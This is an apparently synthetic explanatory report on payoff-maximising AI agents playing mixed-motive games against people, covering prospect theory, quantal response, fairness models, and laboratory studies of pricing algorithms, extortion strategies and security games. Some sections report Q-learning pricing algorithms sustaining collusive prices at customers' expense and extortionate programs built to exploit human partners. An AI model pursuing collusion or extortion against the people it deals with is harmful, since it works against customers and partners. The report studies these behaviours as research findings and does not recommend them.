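# AI agents that maximise expected payoff, playing mixed-motive games with people who do not

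## Mixed-motive games and how people's choices depart from expected utility

In a mixed-motive game, each player's result depends on everyone's choices, and the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two drivers who meet on a single-track bridge are playing one, because neither wants a crash but each would rather the other backed up. So are a buyer and a seller haggling over a house. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, traditionally assumes that every player chooses whatever gives them the highest average payoff. Many AI agents come close to doing this, because their designers train them to collect as much reward as possible. People fit the assumption much less well. They mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, misjudge probabilities, give up money to avoid an unfair split, and sometimes pick the wrong option by mistake.

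### Three games and their equilibria

A payoff matrix has a row for each action open to one player and a column for each action open to the other. Each cell holds two payoffs, the row player's first. The three matrices below come from Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, who simulated learning agents in small two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects can each stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect), and the payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign:

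| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting gives 0 rather than −1 against a cooperator, and −2 rather than −3 against a defector. It is therefore the best response to either action, and cooperation is "dominated". In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

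In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can settle for a hare:

| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hunt hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither hunter has a reason to abandon a partner who is sure to hunt stag, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is another. If the other hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p from hunting stag and 1 + p from hunting hare. These are equal at p = ½, so a hunter who thinks p is higher than that should hunt stag. Cooperation can fail here because the hunters don't trust each other enough, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player is tempted to defect even if the other is sure to cooperate.

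In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In each equilibrium in fixed actions, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, the drivers use mixed strategies, choosing at random with set probabilities. A player will randomise between two actions only if they have the same expected payoff. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the expected payoff is −(1 − p) for swerving and p − 10(1 − p) for going straight, and these are equal at p = 9/10. So each driver swerves nine times in ten, and they crash in one round in a hundred on average.

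There is something odd about that 9/10. It is the number that leaves the *other* driver indifferent, so it depends on how the other driver weighs a crash against a humiliation. Change how one player evaluates the outcomes and the other player's equilibrium behaviour changes. (Some theorists read a mixed strategy as a description of what others expect of a player, an "equilibrium in beliefs", which spares them from assuming that anybody wants to randomise.)

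### What a reward-maximising learner learns

For each action, an expected-utility agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total. In economics, utility may not rise in proportion to money, so a second million may add less utility than the first. For the AI agents in this report, utility is the payoff.

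Nobody has to program that rule in. Q-learning, a standard learning method, produces it from experience. The learner keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in situation s, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and after each round makes a correction. Waldner and colleagues used this version:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[R - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

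R is the reward the learner just received, r̄ is its average reward per round, s′ is its new situation, and η is a small step size (0.01 in their simulations). The bracketed term is one noisy sample of how much better than average things go after taking action a. Each correction moves the estimate a hundredth of the way towards the latest sample, so over many rounds the estimate approaches the samples' mean. That mean weights each outcome by how often it happens, with no extra weight for losses or rare events.

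Once the estimates have settled, the action with the highest Q leads to the best stream of rewards. If another action led to a better stream, its samples would raise its estimate above the rest and the learner would switch, so the learner ends up maximising average reward. This requires the learner to keep trying every action now and then; Waldner and colleagues had theirs act at random 30% of the time at first and 1% by the end. It also requires the surroundings to stay the same. When the other player is learning too, each player's best action keeps changing, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to maximise its average reward.

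### How people weigh gains, losses and odds

In *Prospect theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky criticised expected utility as a description of how people choose under risk. They found that people give too little weight to merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones, which they called the certainty effect.

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports a later demonstration with 156 money managers. They first chose between 25,000 dollars for certain and a bet on the next day's Dow Jones index. The bet paid 25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and 75,000 if it rose by more. The certain sum was chosen by 68%. The second problem was the same, except that both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% took the bet. An expected-utility agent cannot switch from the certain sum to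 the bet, whatever its utility function, because the change removes the same 25,000 payoff from both options. However, 53% of the managers made that switch, as did 46% of 98 Stanford students with smaller sums at stake, some of whom played for real.

Prospect theory replaces both ingredients of the expected-utility calculation. In place of the payoff it puts a value v(x), where x is the gain or loss from a reference point:

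$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent 0.88 makes the difference between 10 and 20 feel larger than the difference between 110 and 120. The factor 2.25, usually written λ, is loss aversion. In place of the probability p goes a decision weight, with separate curves for gains and losses:

$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad w^{-}(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

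with γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. On these figures a 5% chance of winning counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%. The data behind the curves look much the same. The median participant thought a 5% chance of 100 dollars worth 14 dollars, and a 95% chance worth only 78.

The cumulative version of the theory, the one in general use, ranks the outcomes and applies the curve to the chance of doing at least as well as each gain, or at least as badly as each loss. Applying the curve to each outcome's probability separately can make the modelled person prefer an option that is plainly worse. Suppose someone rolls a die and wins that many dollars if the number is even, but loses that many if it is odd. The weight on winning $4 is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), the transformed chance of winning $4 or more minus the transformed chance of winning more than $4.

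An expected-utility agent accepts a gamble with an even chance of +3 or −2, because its expected value is 0.5. A Q-learner that faces the gamble repeatedly ends up with an estimate for accepting about 0.5 higher than its estimate for declining. For the prospect-theory person with a reference point of zero, the gain is worth 3^0.88 ≈ 2.63 with a weight of 0.421, and the loss is worth −2.25 × 2^0.88 ≈ −4.14 with a weight of 0.454. The total is 1.11 − 1.88, or about −0.8. This person declines, because declining is worth zero.

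The choice depends heavily on using that zero as the reference point. For someone already counting on the 3, winning is no change, losing is a drop of 5, and declining is a certain drop of 3. The gamble is now worth about −4.2 and declining about −5.9, so the same person with the same parameters accepts. In a laboratory, the experimenter can more or less set the reference point by how the question is worded. In a repeated game, modellers have to guess it. Waldner and colleagues tried a running average of the player's own payoffs, a running average of the opponent's, and the payoff the player expects.

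The standard parameters also deserve some caution. They are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, whom Tversky and Kahneman paid a flat fee for three one-hour sessions. Tversky and Kahneman emphasised the qualitative pattern more than the estimates, and researchers still dispute how well the theory describes people in general. The loss-aversion figure at least has a clear basis. The median participant wanted a possible gain of 202 dollars before accepting an even chance of losing 100.

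### Noise, fairness and limited foresight

Both the expected-utility agent and the prospect-theory person always take whichever option they rate highest. Real people waver. Quantal response is a model in which people choose better actions more often, but not always. In its usual logit form, the probability of action a depends on its expected payoff π(a):

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{\theta \pi(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta \pi(b)}}$$

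The precision θ runs from zero, where choice is uniformly random, to infinity, where it becomes a best response. Between these extremes, players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this model of choice into an equilibrium concept, in which players respond noisily to correct beliefs about each other's noisy play. As the noise shrinks, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium.

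Quantal response equilibrium predicts the behaviour of real participants reasonably well. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which people who met a new partner each round still cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds. A precision of 0.4 gives roughly that rate. In a coordination game, the same precision predicts that players will choose the more accommodating action about 40% of the time. Participants chose it 37% of the time, while the symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts 25%. Goeree and colleagues add that there is no reason in general to expect a precision that fits one experiment to fit another.

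Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok raised a more basic objection in 2008. They argued that quantal response can fit any behaviour, and so explains nothing, if there is enough freedom in how the errors behave. This is true of the most general version of the model. Goeree and colleagues reply that in practice everybody assumes errors that are independent and alike across actions, and that the model then does rule out some behaviour. For example, it cannot predict that people will choose a dominated action more than half the time. Goeree and colleagues concede that this is a loose constraint for a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

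Fairness calls for a different kind of formula. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that a player with payoff x, facing another with payoff y, has the utility

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\,0) - \beta \max(x - y,\,0)$$

In this model of inequity aversion, α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead, where β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α. Someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a spare dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Someone with α = 4 will give up a dollar to reduce a richer partner's payoff by $1.25.

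In the ultimatum game, the standard illustration, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but an inequity-averse responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), where α is the weight they put on getting less than the other player. This threshold is 20% when α is one third and 30% when α is 0.75. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and about 4% were below 20%.

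Nunnari and Pozzi's (2022) *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* pooled 289 estimates of this model and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A person with that α rejects any offer under about 24%. In a different game, however, the same preferences can have no visible effect. In experiments in four countries, nine proposers competed for one responder, who was taking practically everything after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt showed that their model predicts this outcome however much the players dislike inequality, because no single proposer can prevent the unequal split.

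Level-k reasoning is a model of limited foresight in which a level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) left level-k reasoning out of their models of attackers because an attacker who has already watched the defender's strategy does not need to guess it.

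### Goals, risk and error

These models describe three kinds of departure, which are easy to confuse because they can produce the same action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix above, for example, different kinds of departure could lead a person to cooperate.

Fairness could make people prefer to return cooperation. Defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 0 and the cooperator −3, which an inequity-averse defector values at −3β, while mutual cooperation is worth −1. Anyone with β above one third would therefore rather cooperate with a cooperator, though they would still defect on a defector. Between two such people, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Nunnari and Pozzi's mean β of 0.331 is almost exactly at this threshold, so the average is little help in predicting play on this matrix, which depends on how many people are above the threshold and how many are below it.

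Loss aversion cannot explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the reference point is the same for both actions. Defecting gives a player a better outcome than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Under cumulative prospect theory, people never prefer an option that is worse in every case, so no value of the loss-aversion parameter λ makes cooperating more attractive than defecting. Loss aversion can affect choices in Chicken and the Stag Hunt, where the better action depends on what a player expects the other to do.

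Error could explain some cooperation. Cooperating in this matrix gives a player exactly 1 less than defecting, whatever the other player does, so the logit formula gives a cooperation rate of 1/(1 + e^θ), where θ is the precision. That rate is 27% when θ is 1 and under 2% when θ is 4.

A cooperation rate of a quarter might therefore come from a fair-minded minority or from a careless population, and one experiment won't show which. Raising the stakes helps, since people's errors should shrink as they cost more. Fehr and Schmidt cite an ultimatum experiment in Indonesia with a sum worth three months of the participants' income. There, 57% of the offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only 5% were below 20%. Carelessness is a poor explanation for these offers, though proposers may have been motivated as much by fear of rejection as by kindness.

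The distinction also affects how an agent should respond to the behaviour. An inequity-averse person who rejects an offer of a fifth of the money has not made a mistake, because Fehr and Schmidt's model keeps the assumption of rationality and changes only what the person wants. An agent that counts the rejection as the human's loss is wrongly treating money as the measure of what that person wants. A slip is a choice the person would take back, and a good partner allows for it. Attitudes to risk are harder to classify as preferences or mistakes. Treating a 5% chance as 13% looks like a misjudgement. Minding a loss twice as much as an equal gain might also be a misjudgement, or it might just be how losses feel.

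### Two ways for a human model to be wrong

An agent's human model is its assumption, stated or implicit, about how a person chooses. A *misspecified* model has the wrong form, so no setting of its parameters reproduces the person's behaviour. A *miscalibrated* model has the right form but the wrong parameter values.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give an example of misspecification. Offered 100 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 130, people tend to take the 100, although the gamble is worth 104 on average. Many robots model people with the logit formula over expected payoffs. At any precision, that formula gives the gamble at least an even chance, so it cannot predict that most people will take the 100, however much data it is fitted to. Prospect theory can, because it gives an 80% chance of a gain a weight of only about 0.61. Kwon and colleagues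 kept the logit formula but replaced expected payoffs with prospect-theory values, which allows for both systematic bias and noise. Prospect theory still cannot explain why anybody rejects a fifth of the money in an ultimatum game, because it values some money above none from every reference point.

Miscalibration can lead an agent to predict the wrong choice even if it has the right theory of its partner and takes λ from a respectable source. In the earlier gamble on +3 or −2, with the other parameters at their usual values, the modelled person declines if λ is above roughly 1.32 and accepts if it is lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 1.955 across 607 estimates from 150 articles, which is below the customary 2.25 but still well above the threshold for declining. *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit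 that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) summarises earlier meta-analyses with lower estimates, between 1.49 and 1.73 for consumers' brand choices and 1.31 for lotteries with gains and losses. With λ at 1.31, the modelled person narrowly accepts the gamble.

An agent's model of other players can also be misspecified when it is only implicit. A Q-learner trained only against copies of itself has never played against anyone who would turn down that gamble or an offer of a fifth of the total, so it has learned to play as if others would accept both.

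## The case for treating the human as another payoff maximiser

A Q-learner trained only against copies of itself treats people as payoff maximisers by default. Some designers make the same assumption on purpose, for respectable reasons. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a good enough strategy works against anybody. A learner that adjusts to people's behaviour doesn't need a theory of their motives. And an agent that assumes payoff maximisation has no psychological parameters to estimate badly.

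### A guarantee against any opponent

Suppose an agent and a person each pick heads or tails at the same moment. The agent wins 2 if both pick heads, wins 1 if both pick tails, and loses 1 if they differ. The person's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. If the agent picks heads with probability x, it averages 3x − 1 when the person picks heads and 1 − 2x when the person picks tails. At x = 0.4 both averages are 0.2, so the agent averages 0.2 per round whatever the person does. This is its minimax strategy, the one with the best worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value like this 0.2, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

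The calculation doesn't use any information about the person's psychology. Someone who dreads losing 2 might pick heads only one time in five, and the agent would still average 0.2. An agent that predicted this habit could pick tails every time and average 0.6. But if it guessed wrong, or the person noticed and switched to heads, it would lose 1 in every round.

Some older experiments suggest that such guesses earn little. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) cites three from 1961 to 1972 in which people played zero-sum games against a computer that used its minimax strategy, and were not very good at playing their own. In 2002 Shachat and Swarthout matched people with learning programs in games whose only equilibrium is mixed. The programs responded to people's departures from equilibrium, but too weakly to earn significantly more. By contrast, Coricelli found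 in 2001 that people could exploit a program with a biased learning rule in zero-sum games. The designer of a chess or poker program who ignores psychology therefore seems to give up little and to gain some protection against exploitation.

### Learning without a theory of the person

Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it estimates how much reward each action brings without representing what produces the reward. It treats the person as part of the environment. If people turn down low offers, the estimates for low offers fall, whether people refuse out of anger, confusion or a habit that no psychologist has described. By contrast, an agent built on prospect theory can anticipate only the departures from payoff maximisation that the theory describes.

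Treating the human as a payoff maximiser leaves the agent with fewer parameters to estimate. A full behavioural model of one person might need a loss-aversion parameter λ, two probability curves, a reference point, two fairness weights and a precision. Published estimates of λ alone differ enough to change the predicted choice in the gamble on +3 or −2. An agent can't estimate all of these from ten rounds of play, and a bad estimate may do more harm than the crude assumption that the person maximises payoff. That assumption also predicts well in some games, such as Fehr and Schmidt's market with nine competing proposers.

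An agent that assumes the human maximises payoff is guessing that λ is 1, the fairness weights are 0 and the precision is infinite. This guess is as definite as any other, and how safe it is depends on what the agent loses if it is wrong.

### What the guarantee is worth when interests overlap

An agent can find the strategy with the best worst-case payoff in any game, because it needs to know only its own payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, that strategy is to defect, which guarantees −2, although mutual cooperation would bring −1. In the Stag Hunt, it is to hunt hare, which guarantees 1, although two stag hunters get 3 each. The guarantee still holds in these games, but it is lower than what each player would get if both cooperated, whereas in a zero-sum game no outcome is better for both players than another.

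The other player's mistakes also matter more in mixed-motive games than in zero-sum ones. In a zero-sum game, an agent playing its equilibrium strategy can expect at least the value of the game, whatever mistakes the person makes. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight because a sensible opponent would swerve gets −10 if the opponent slips. By the earlier calculation, going straight is worse than swerving once slips happen more than one time in ten. Assuming that the person maximises payoff also doesn't settle which equilibrium to play, since two payoff maximisers who each expect the other to swerve will crash.

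For this reason, the methods that won at poker transfer poorly to other games. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) ran 25 algorithms against one another in repeated two-player games, with two actions per player and 144 payoff structures. Algorithms that minimise regret, meaning the shortfall from what the best fixed choice would have earned, did poorly, although regret minimisation is the central component of champion poker programs. Q-learning ranked 17th on average payoff in games of 100 and 1,000 rounds but 7th in games of 50,000, so it adapted fairly well given enough time. No people took part in this tournament, and few people would play that many rounds.

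### An offer that a fair-minded person refuses

The ultimatum game shows how much payoff the wrong guess can lose. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to a responder with envy weight α, and rejecting is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), the threshold given earlier, which is one third when α is 1.

A proposer divides $10 in whole dollars and must offer at least $1. If it was trained against payoff maximisers, it has learned that they accept $1, which leaves it with $9, so it offers $1. The responder with α = 1 refuses, and the proposer earns nothing. That responder would have accepted $4, leaving the proposer with $6.

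Underestimating α loses the proposer more than overestimating it. Suppose the responder's α is 0.467, the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, so that they accept anything above about 24% of the sum. A proposer that believes α is 1 offers a third and keeps 67%, when it could have kept 76%. A proposer that believes α is 0 offers almost nothing, is rejected, and keeps nothing. Simplicity is a weak defence for assuming that α is 0 when that error loses the most.

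If the proposer is still learning, it will recover. Suppose each round stands alone and training has left it with estimates of 9, 8, 7 and 6 for offers of $1, $2, $3 and $4. With the step size of 0.01 from the earlier example, each rejection lowers the estimate for that offer by 1%. The proposer will not choose $4 until the estimates for the three lower offers have all fallen below 6, which takes 41, 29 and 16 rejections, 86 in total. Occasionally trying $4 at random would not help, because the estimate for $4 is already right and the other three are too high. With a step size of 0.1, it takes only nine rejections, but the estimates fluctuate more when responders differ.

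An agent that bargains with thousands of customers a day would quickly receive 86 rejections, but one that bargains with its owner's landlord once a year never would. To recover, the agent must also count a refusal as a reward of zero, and its designers must have left updating switched on. Many deployed agents have fixed behaviour, and a proposer of this kind would offer the thousandth responder the same $1 it offered the first. Self-play also left agents unprepared for people in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

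### People who teach the learner

Leaving the updating on creates a different problem, because a responder who realises the proposer is learning can reject $4 as well and hold out for $6.

Dürsch and colleagues tested how people play against computer programs that learn. More than 600 participants, most of them playing online for a place on a high-score list and the rest in a laboratory for cash, each ran a firm against a computer for 40 rounds. Both firms chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The participants knew that they faced a computer but not which of five learning rules it followed. One program produced (108 − q)/2, its best response to the person's previous quantity q, plus some noise. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. But if a person keeps producing 54, this program cuts its output to 27, and the person earns 1,458 while the program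 earns 729.

People exploited every program except the one that imitated whichever firm had just earned more. They earned the most against the program that learned from reward, which repeated quantities in proportion to the profit they had brought, though luck played a large part. In a sense these results support treating people as payoff maximisers, since the participants pursued profit with more foresight than the programs did. The programs failed because they treated the person's behaviour as something their own choices could not influence.

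### Pricing algorithms in laboratory markets

Economists have studied how Q-learners play against people mainly because regulators worry about pricing software. In these experiments, cooperation between firms is collusion, so customers are worse off when the players do well jointly.

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used a market with 60 computerised customers, each willing to pay up to 4 for one unit. Firms chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the cheapest firm made all the sales, or shared them if firms tied. With two firms, each earns 120 per round if both charge 4 and 30 if both charge 1. If one charges 3 while the other charges 4, the cheaper firm earns 180 that round. Werner trained Q-learners against each other in simulated markets and selected one that was profitable, hard to exploit and forgiving. He then froze it, so it reacted to people's prices but did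 not learn from them. It charged 4 if all firms had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charged 1, a strategy game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift.

Werner froze the algorithm because Q-learning is too slow to learn during an experiment with people. With two firms and six prices, the learner maintains 216 estimates and updates one each round. At the selected settings, its rate of random experimentation takes about 69 million rounds to halve, while Werner's participants played 53. Simulations like Waldner and colleagues', which used Q-learners and prospect-theory players, can run for as long as a learner needs, but they don't include people.

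Werner recruited 313 participants. In two-firm markets, the average price was 3.97 with two algorithms, 2.48 with two people, and 2.61 with one of each. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so the algorithm colluded with a person about as well as another person would have, and far less well than with another algorithm.

The reason is how people played against it. The most profitable reply was to charge 4 in every round, and by the last of three repeated games an estimated 61% of participants did so. Another 29% charged 3 whenever the algorithm was about to charge 4, and charged 1 while it punished them. This earned them 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, compared with 120 for steady cooperation, and it cut the algorithm's average to 15. The remaining 10% always charged 1. The undercutters may have enjoyed beating their rival, or they may not have realised that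 cooperating would earn them more, but we can't tell which from the prices alone.

With one person and two algorithms, undercutting in alternate rounds now earns the person more than cooperating, an average of 100 against 80. Yet an estimated 48% of people cooperated and 29% undercut. The payoff-maximising model was wrong in both markets, in opposite directions, and in the second the algorithms benefited from people's cooperation. With two people and one algorithm, the average price was 1.32, against 1.86 for three people, because the two people rarely coordinated on a response to the algorithm.

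A simple rule that does not learn did better at raising prices in a market of that kind. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) ran an experiment with 309 participants in which three firms each chose between a high and a low price. In half the treatments, a hand-written version of tit-for-tat replaced one of the people. It opened with the high price and then chose it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had just done so. When participants did not know whether an algorithm was present, firms in the third game chose the high price 51% of the time with an algorithm and 22% without one. When they did know, the gap was smaller (38% against 28%) and not significant. The algorithm raised profits across the market, but the firm using it earned less than its rivals, who could undercut it while it kept its price high. A payoff-maximising firm would therefore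 prefer a rival to use the algorithm.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, then let people decide whether to use Werner's frozen Q-learner. Their 300 participants played five repeated games in two-firm markets. One group set prices themselves, one could delegate a whole game to the algorithm, and one could take its advice but override it. All of them had practised against the algorithm beforehand, and those who could use it had also seen its record. Two copies of it reliably charge the monopoly price, so payoff maximisers would have adopted it if they expected each other to. Actual adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, depending on the game and the treatment, and declined with experience. By the fifth game the average price was 3.12 without the algorithm, about 2.7 with full delegation and about 2.2 with advice. Participants undercut the algorithm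 and it punished them with low prices. Those taking its advice tended to follow it when it recommended these low prices, but not when it recommended raising them again.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, called extortionate strategies, that seem designed for use against payoff maximisers. An extortionate strategy fixes the ratio between the two players' earnings above the mutual-defection payoff. The opponent earns most by cooperating in every round, and the extortioner then earns more than the opponent does.

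*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what their opponent was. The programs followed fixed probabilities and did not learn. The harsher of the two extortionate programs defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69% of the time when both players had just cooperated, 54% of the time when it had just defected and the person had cooperated, and never otherwise. In theory, this strategy gives it three times the person's share of the surplus. Two generous programs sometimes cooperated after the person defected, and were not designed to earn more than the person. Against every program, a person would earn the most by always cooperating.

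People cooperated with the generous programs 67.7% of the time and with the extortioners 34.2% of the time. The extortioners outscored their own opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners did. A third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a person about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program about 2.9 cents.

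Hilbe and colleagues argue that 60 rounds were enough to work out the best reply, because people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. They favour fairness as the explanation, and more than half of the participants wrote afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But a simple habit of copying the opponent's last move would produce much of the same pattern. Participants cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, and someone who copies the last move will cooperate less with a program that cooperates less.

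Length of play may matter more than Hilbe and colleagues allow. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) describes 40 people who chose production quantities against an extortionate algorithm over several hundred rounds. They came to accept the extortion, as their median quantity fell for about 300 rounds until it was almost at the fully collusive level, and it stayed there. The game was also different, so we can't attribute the different result to length of play alone.

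Incentives also matter when people extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that human extortioners succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that in other games attempted extortion destroys cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in the stronger position earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not. A designer who expects people to give in to pressure will sometimes be right, and the game's payoffs help predict when.

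### Agents that adapt quickly and talk

The best experimental support for this view comes from S++, the agent that won Crandall and colleagues' tournament, which has no model of loss aversion or envy. S++ learns from reward as it plays, but it learns which strategy to follow, whereas Q-learning has to value every move. Before the game, it computes a small set of strategies, including several that propose a compromise and punish departures from it, one that guarantees the highest worst-case payoff, and a simple reinforcement learner. During play, it keeps a running average of its payoffs as an aspiration level, considers only strategies that could meet that level, follows one for a few rounds and then updates. Because it has so few strategies to evaluate, its behaviour can settle within a few dozen rounds.

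People paired with S++ reached mutual cooperation in under 30% of rounds across four games, though pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then added messages from a fixed menu, such as proposals, threats and praise, and called the result S#. Their three studies of S# involved 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the third study, 66 people played Chicken, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game through an interface that hid their partner's identity. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. Pairs of S# did better than either kind of pair involving people, because people tended to abandon cooperation once it was established and to break some of their promises, which usually lowered their own payoffs.

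So an adaptive payoff maximiser can match human partners without a psychological theory. But its designers helped by choosing compromises a person might accept and writing messages a person would understand.

Talk has a similar effect with a very different kind of agent. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a language model that followed a prompt, was not trained on the game's payoffs, and had no memory of earlier games. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. The sessions without chat took place at a different university from the other two, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

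Without chat, an estimated 40% of participants always defected, although the model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games and then played roughly tit-for-tat. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns an average of 150 points per game, while always defecting earns 105. Someone who cared only about money would have cooperated if they had known how the model played. Pessimism about how the model would play is therefore enough to explain this defection, without the unusual preferences needed to explain why people refuse low ultimatum offers. After a single conversation, almost nobody always defected.

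## Planning against a behavioural model of the human

Unlike S#, some agents use a model of how people choose. They fit quantal response, prospect theory or a similar model to people's past choices, then play the best response to the choices it predicts. Yang and colleagues argue for this approach because a strategy designed for a perfectly rational opponent may do badly against anyone else and misses the chance to exploit people's predictable mistakes.

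### Guarding eight gates

Researchers have tested this approach at length in Stackelberg security games. A defender with fewer guards than targets commits in advance to a probability of guarding each target. An attacker studies these probabilities, then picks a target. Security agencies have used software based on such games to plan patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and elsewhere. The early versions assumed that attackers maximise their expected payoff.

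If the defender guards target i with probability xᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff from choosing it is

$$U_i = (1 - x_i)R_i + x_i P_i$$

where Rᵢ is the reward for finding the target unguarded and Pᵢ, a negative number, is the penalty for getting caught. A target with a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a guard 59% of the time is worth about 1.5 points. The defender has a separate set of payoffs, so the game need not be zero-sum. Yang and colleagues left out a zero-sum game from earlier work, partly because three of the defences they wanted to compare become identical there.

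The participants, recruited on the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, played the attacker in a game with eight gates and three guards. They saw the reward, the penalty and the guarding probability for each gate, and chose one to attack. They earned 50 cents plus a cent per point, and learned their results only at the end. Seven payoff structures and ten defences made 70 games, and at least 80 people played each game. Another 80 people had already supplied the choices used to fit the models.

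One defence was designed for a perfectly rational attacker. Another, maximin, was designed for whichever attack would hurt the defender most. The basic prospect-theory defence was designed for an attacker who always picks the gate with the highest prospect-theory value, and Yang and colleagues tried it both with parameters from the literature and with fitted ones. The quantal-response defences modelled the attacker's behaviour as logit choice over expected payoffs, with a precision of 0.76 (from older data) or 0.55 (from the new participants). Two compromise defences, one based on expected payoffs (COBRA) and one on prospect theory, were designed for an attacker who might pick any gate within a set margin of the best one, and guarded against the pick that would hurt the defender most.

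The quantal-response defences did best. They earned significantly more than maximin in all seven structures, more than the perfect-rationality defence in six, and more than COBRA in five. They also beat the basic prospect-theory defence with literature parameters in all seven. Fitting the parameters barely improved the prospect-theory defence, which still lost to the quantal-response defences in all seven, significantly in six.

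The averages below are for one of the seven structures and follow from the guarding probabilities and choices that Yang and colleagues published. Gate 6 is a poor choice for the attacker, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10, but the defender loses 6 if an attack there succeeds.

| Defence | Gate 6 guarded | People choosing gate 6 | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0% | 8% | −0.15 |
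| Maximin | 45% | 0% | −0.19 |
| Prospect theory, literature parameters | 5% | 9% | −0.85 |
| COBRA | 0% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Quantal response, precision 0.76 | 16% | 2% | 1.27 |
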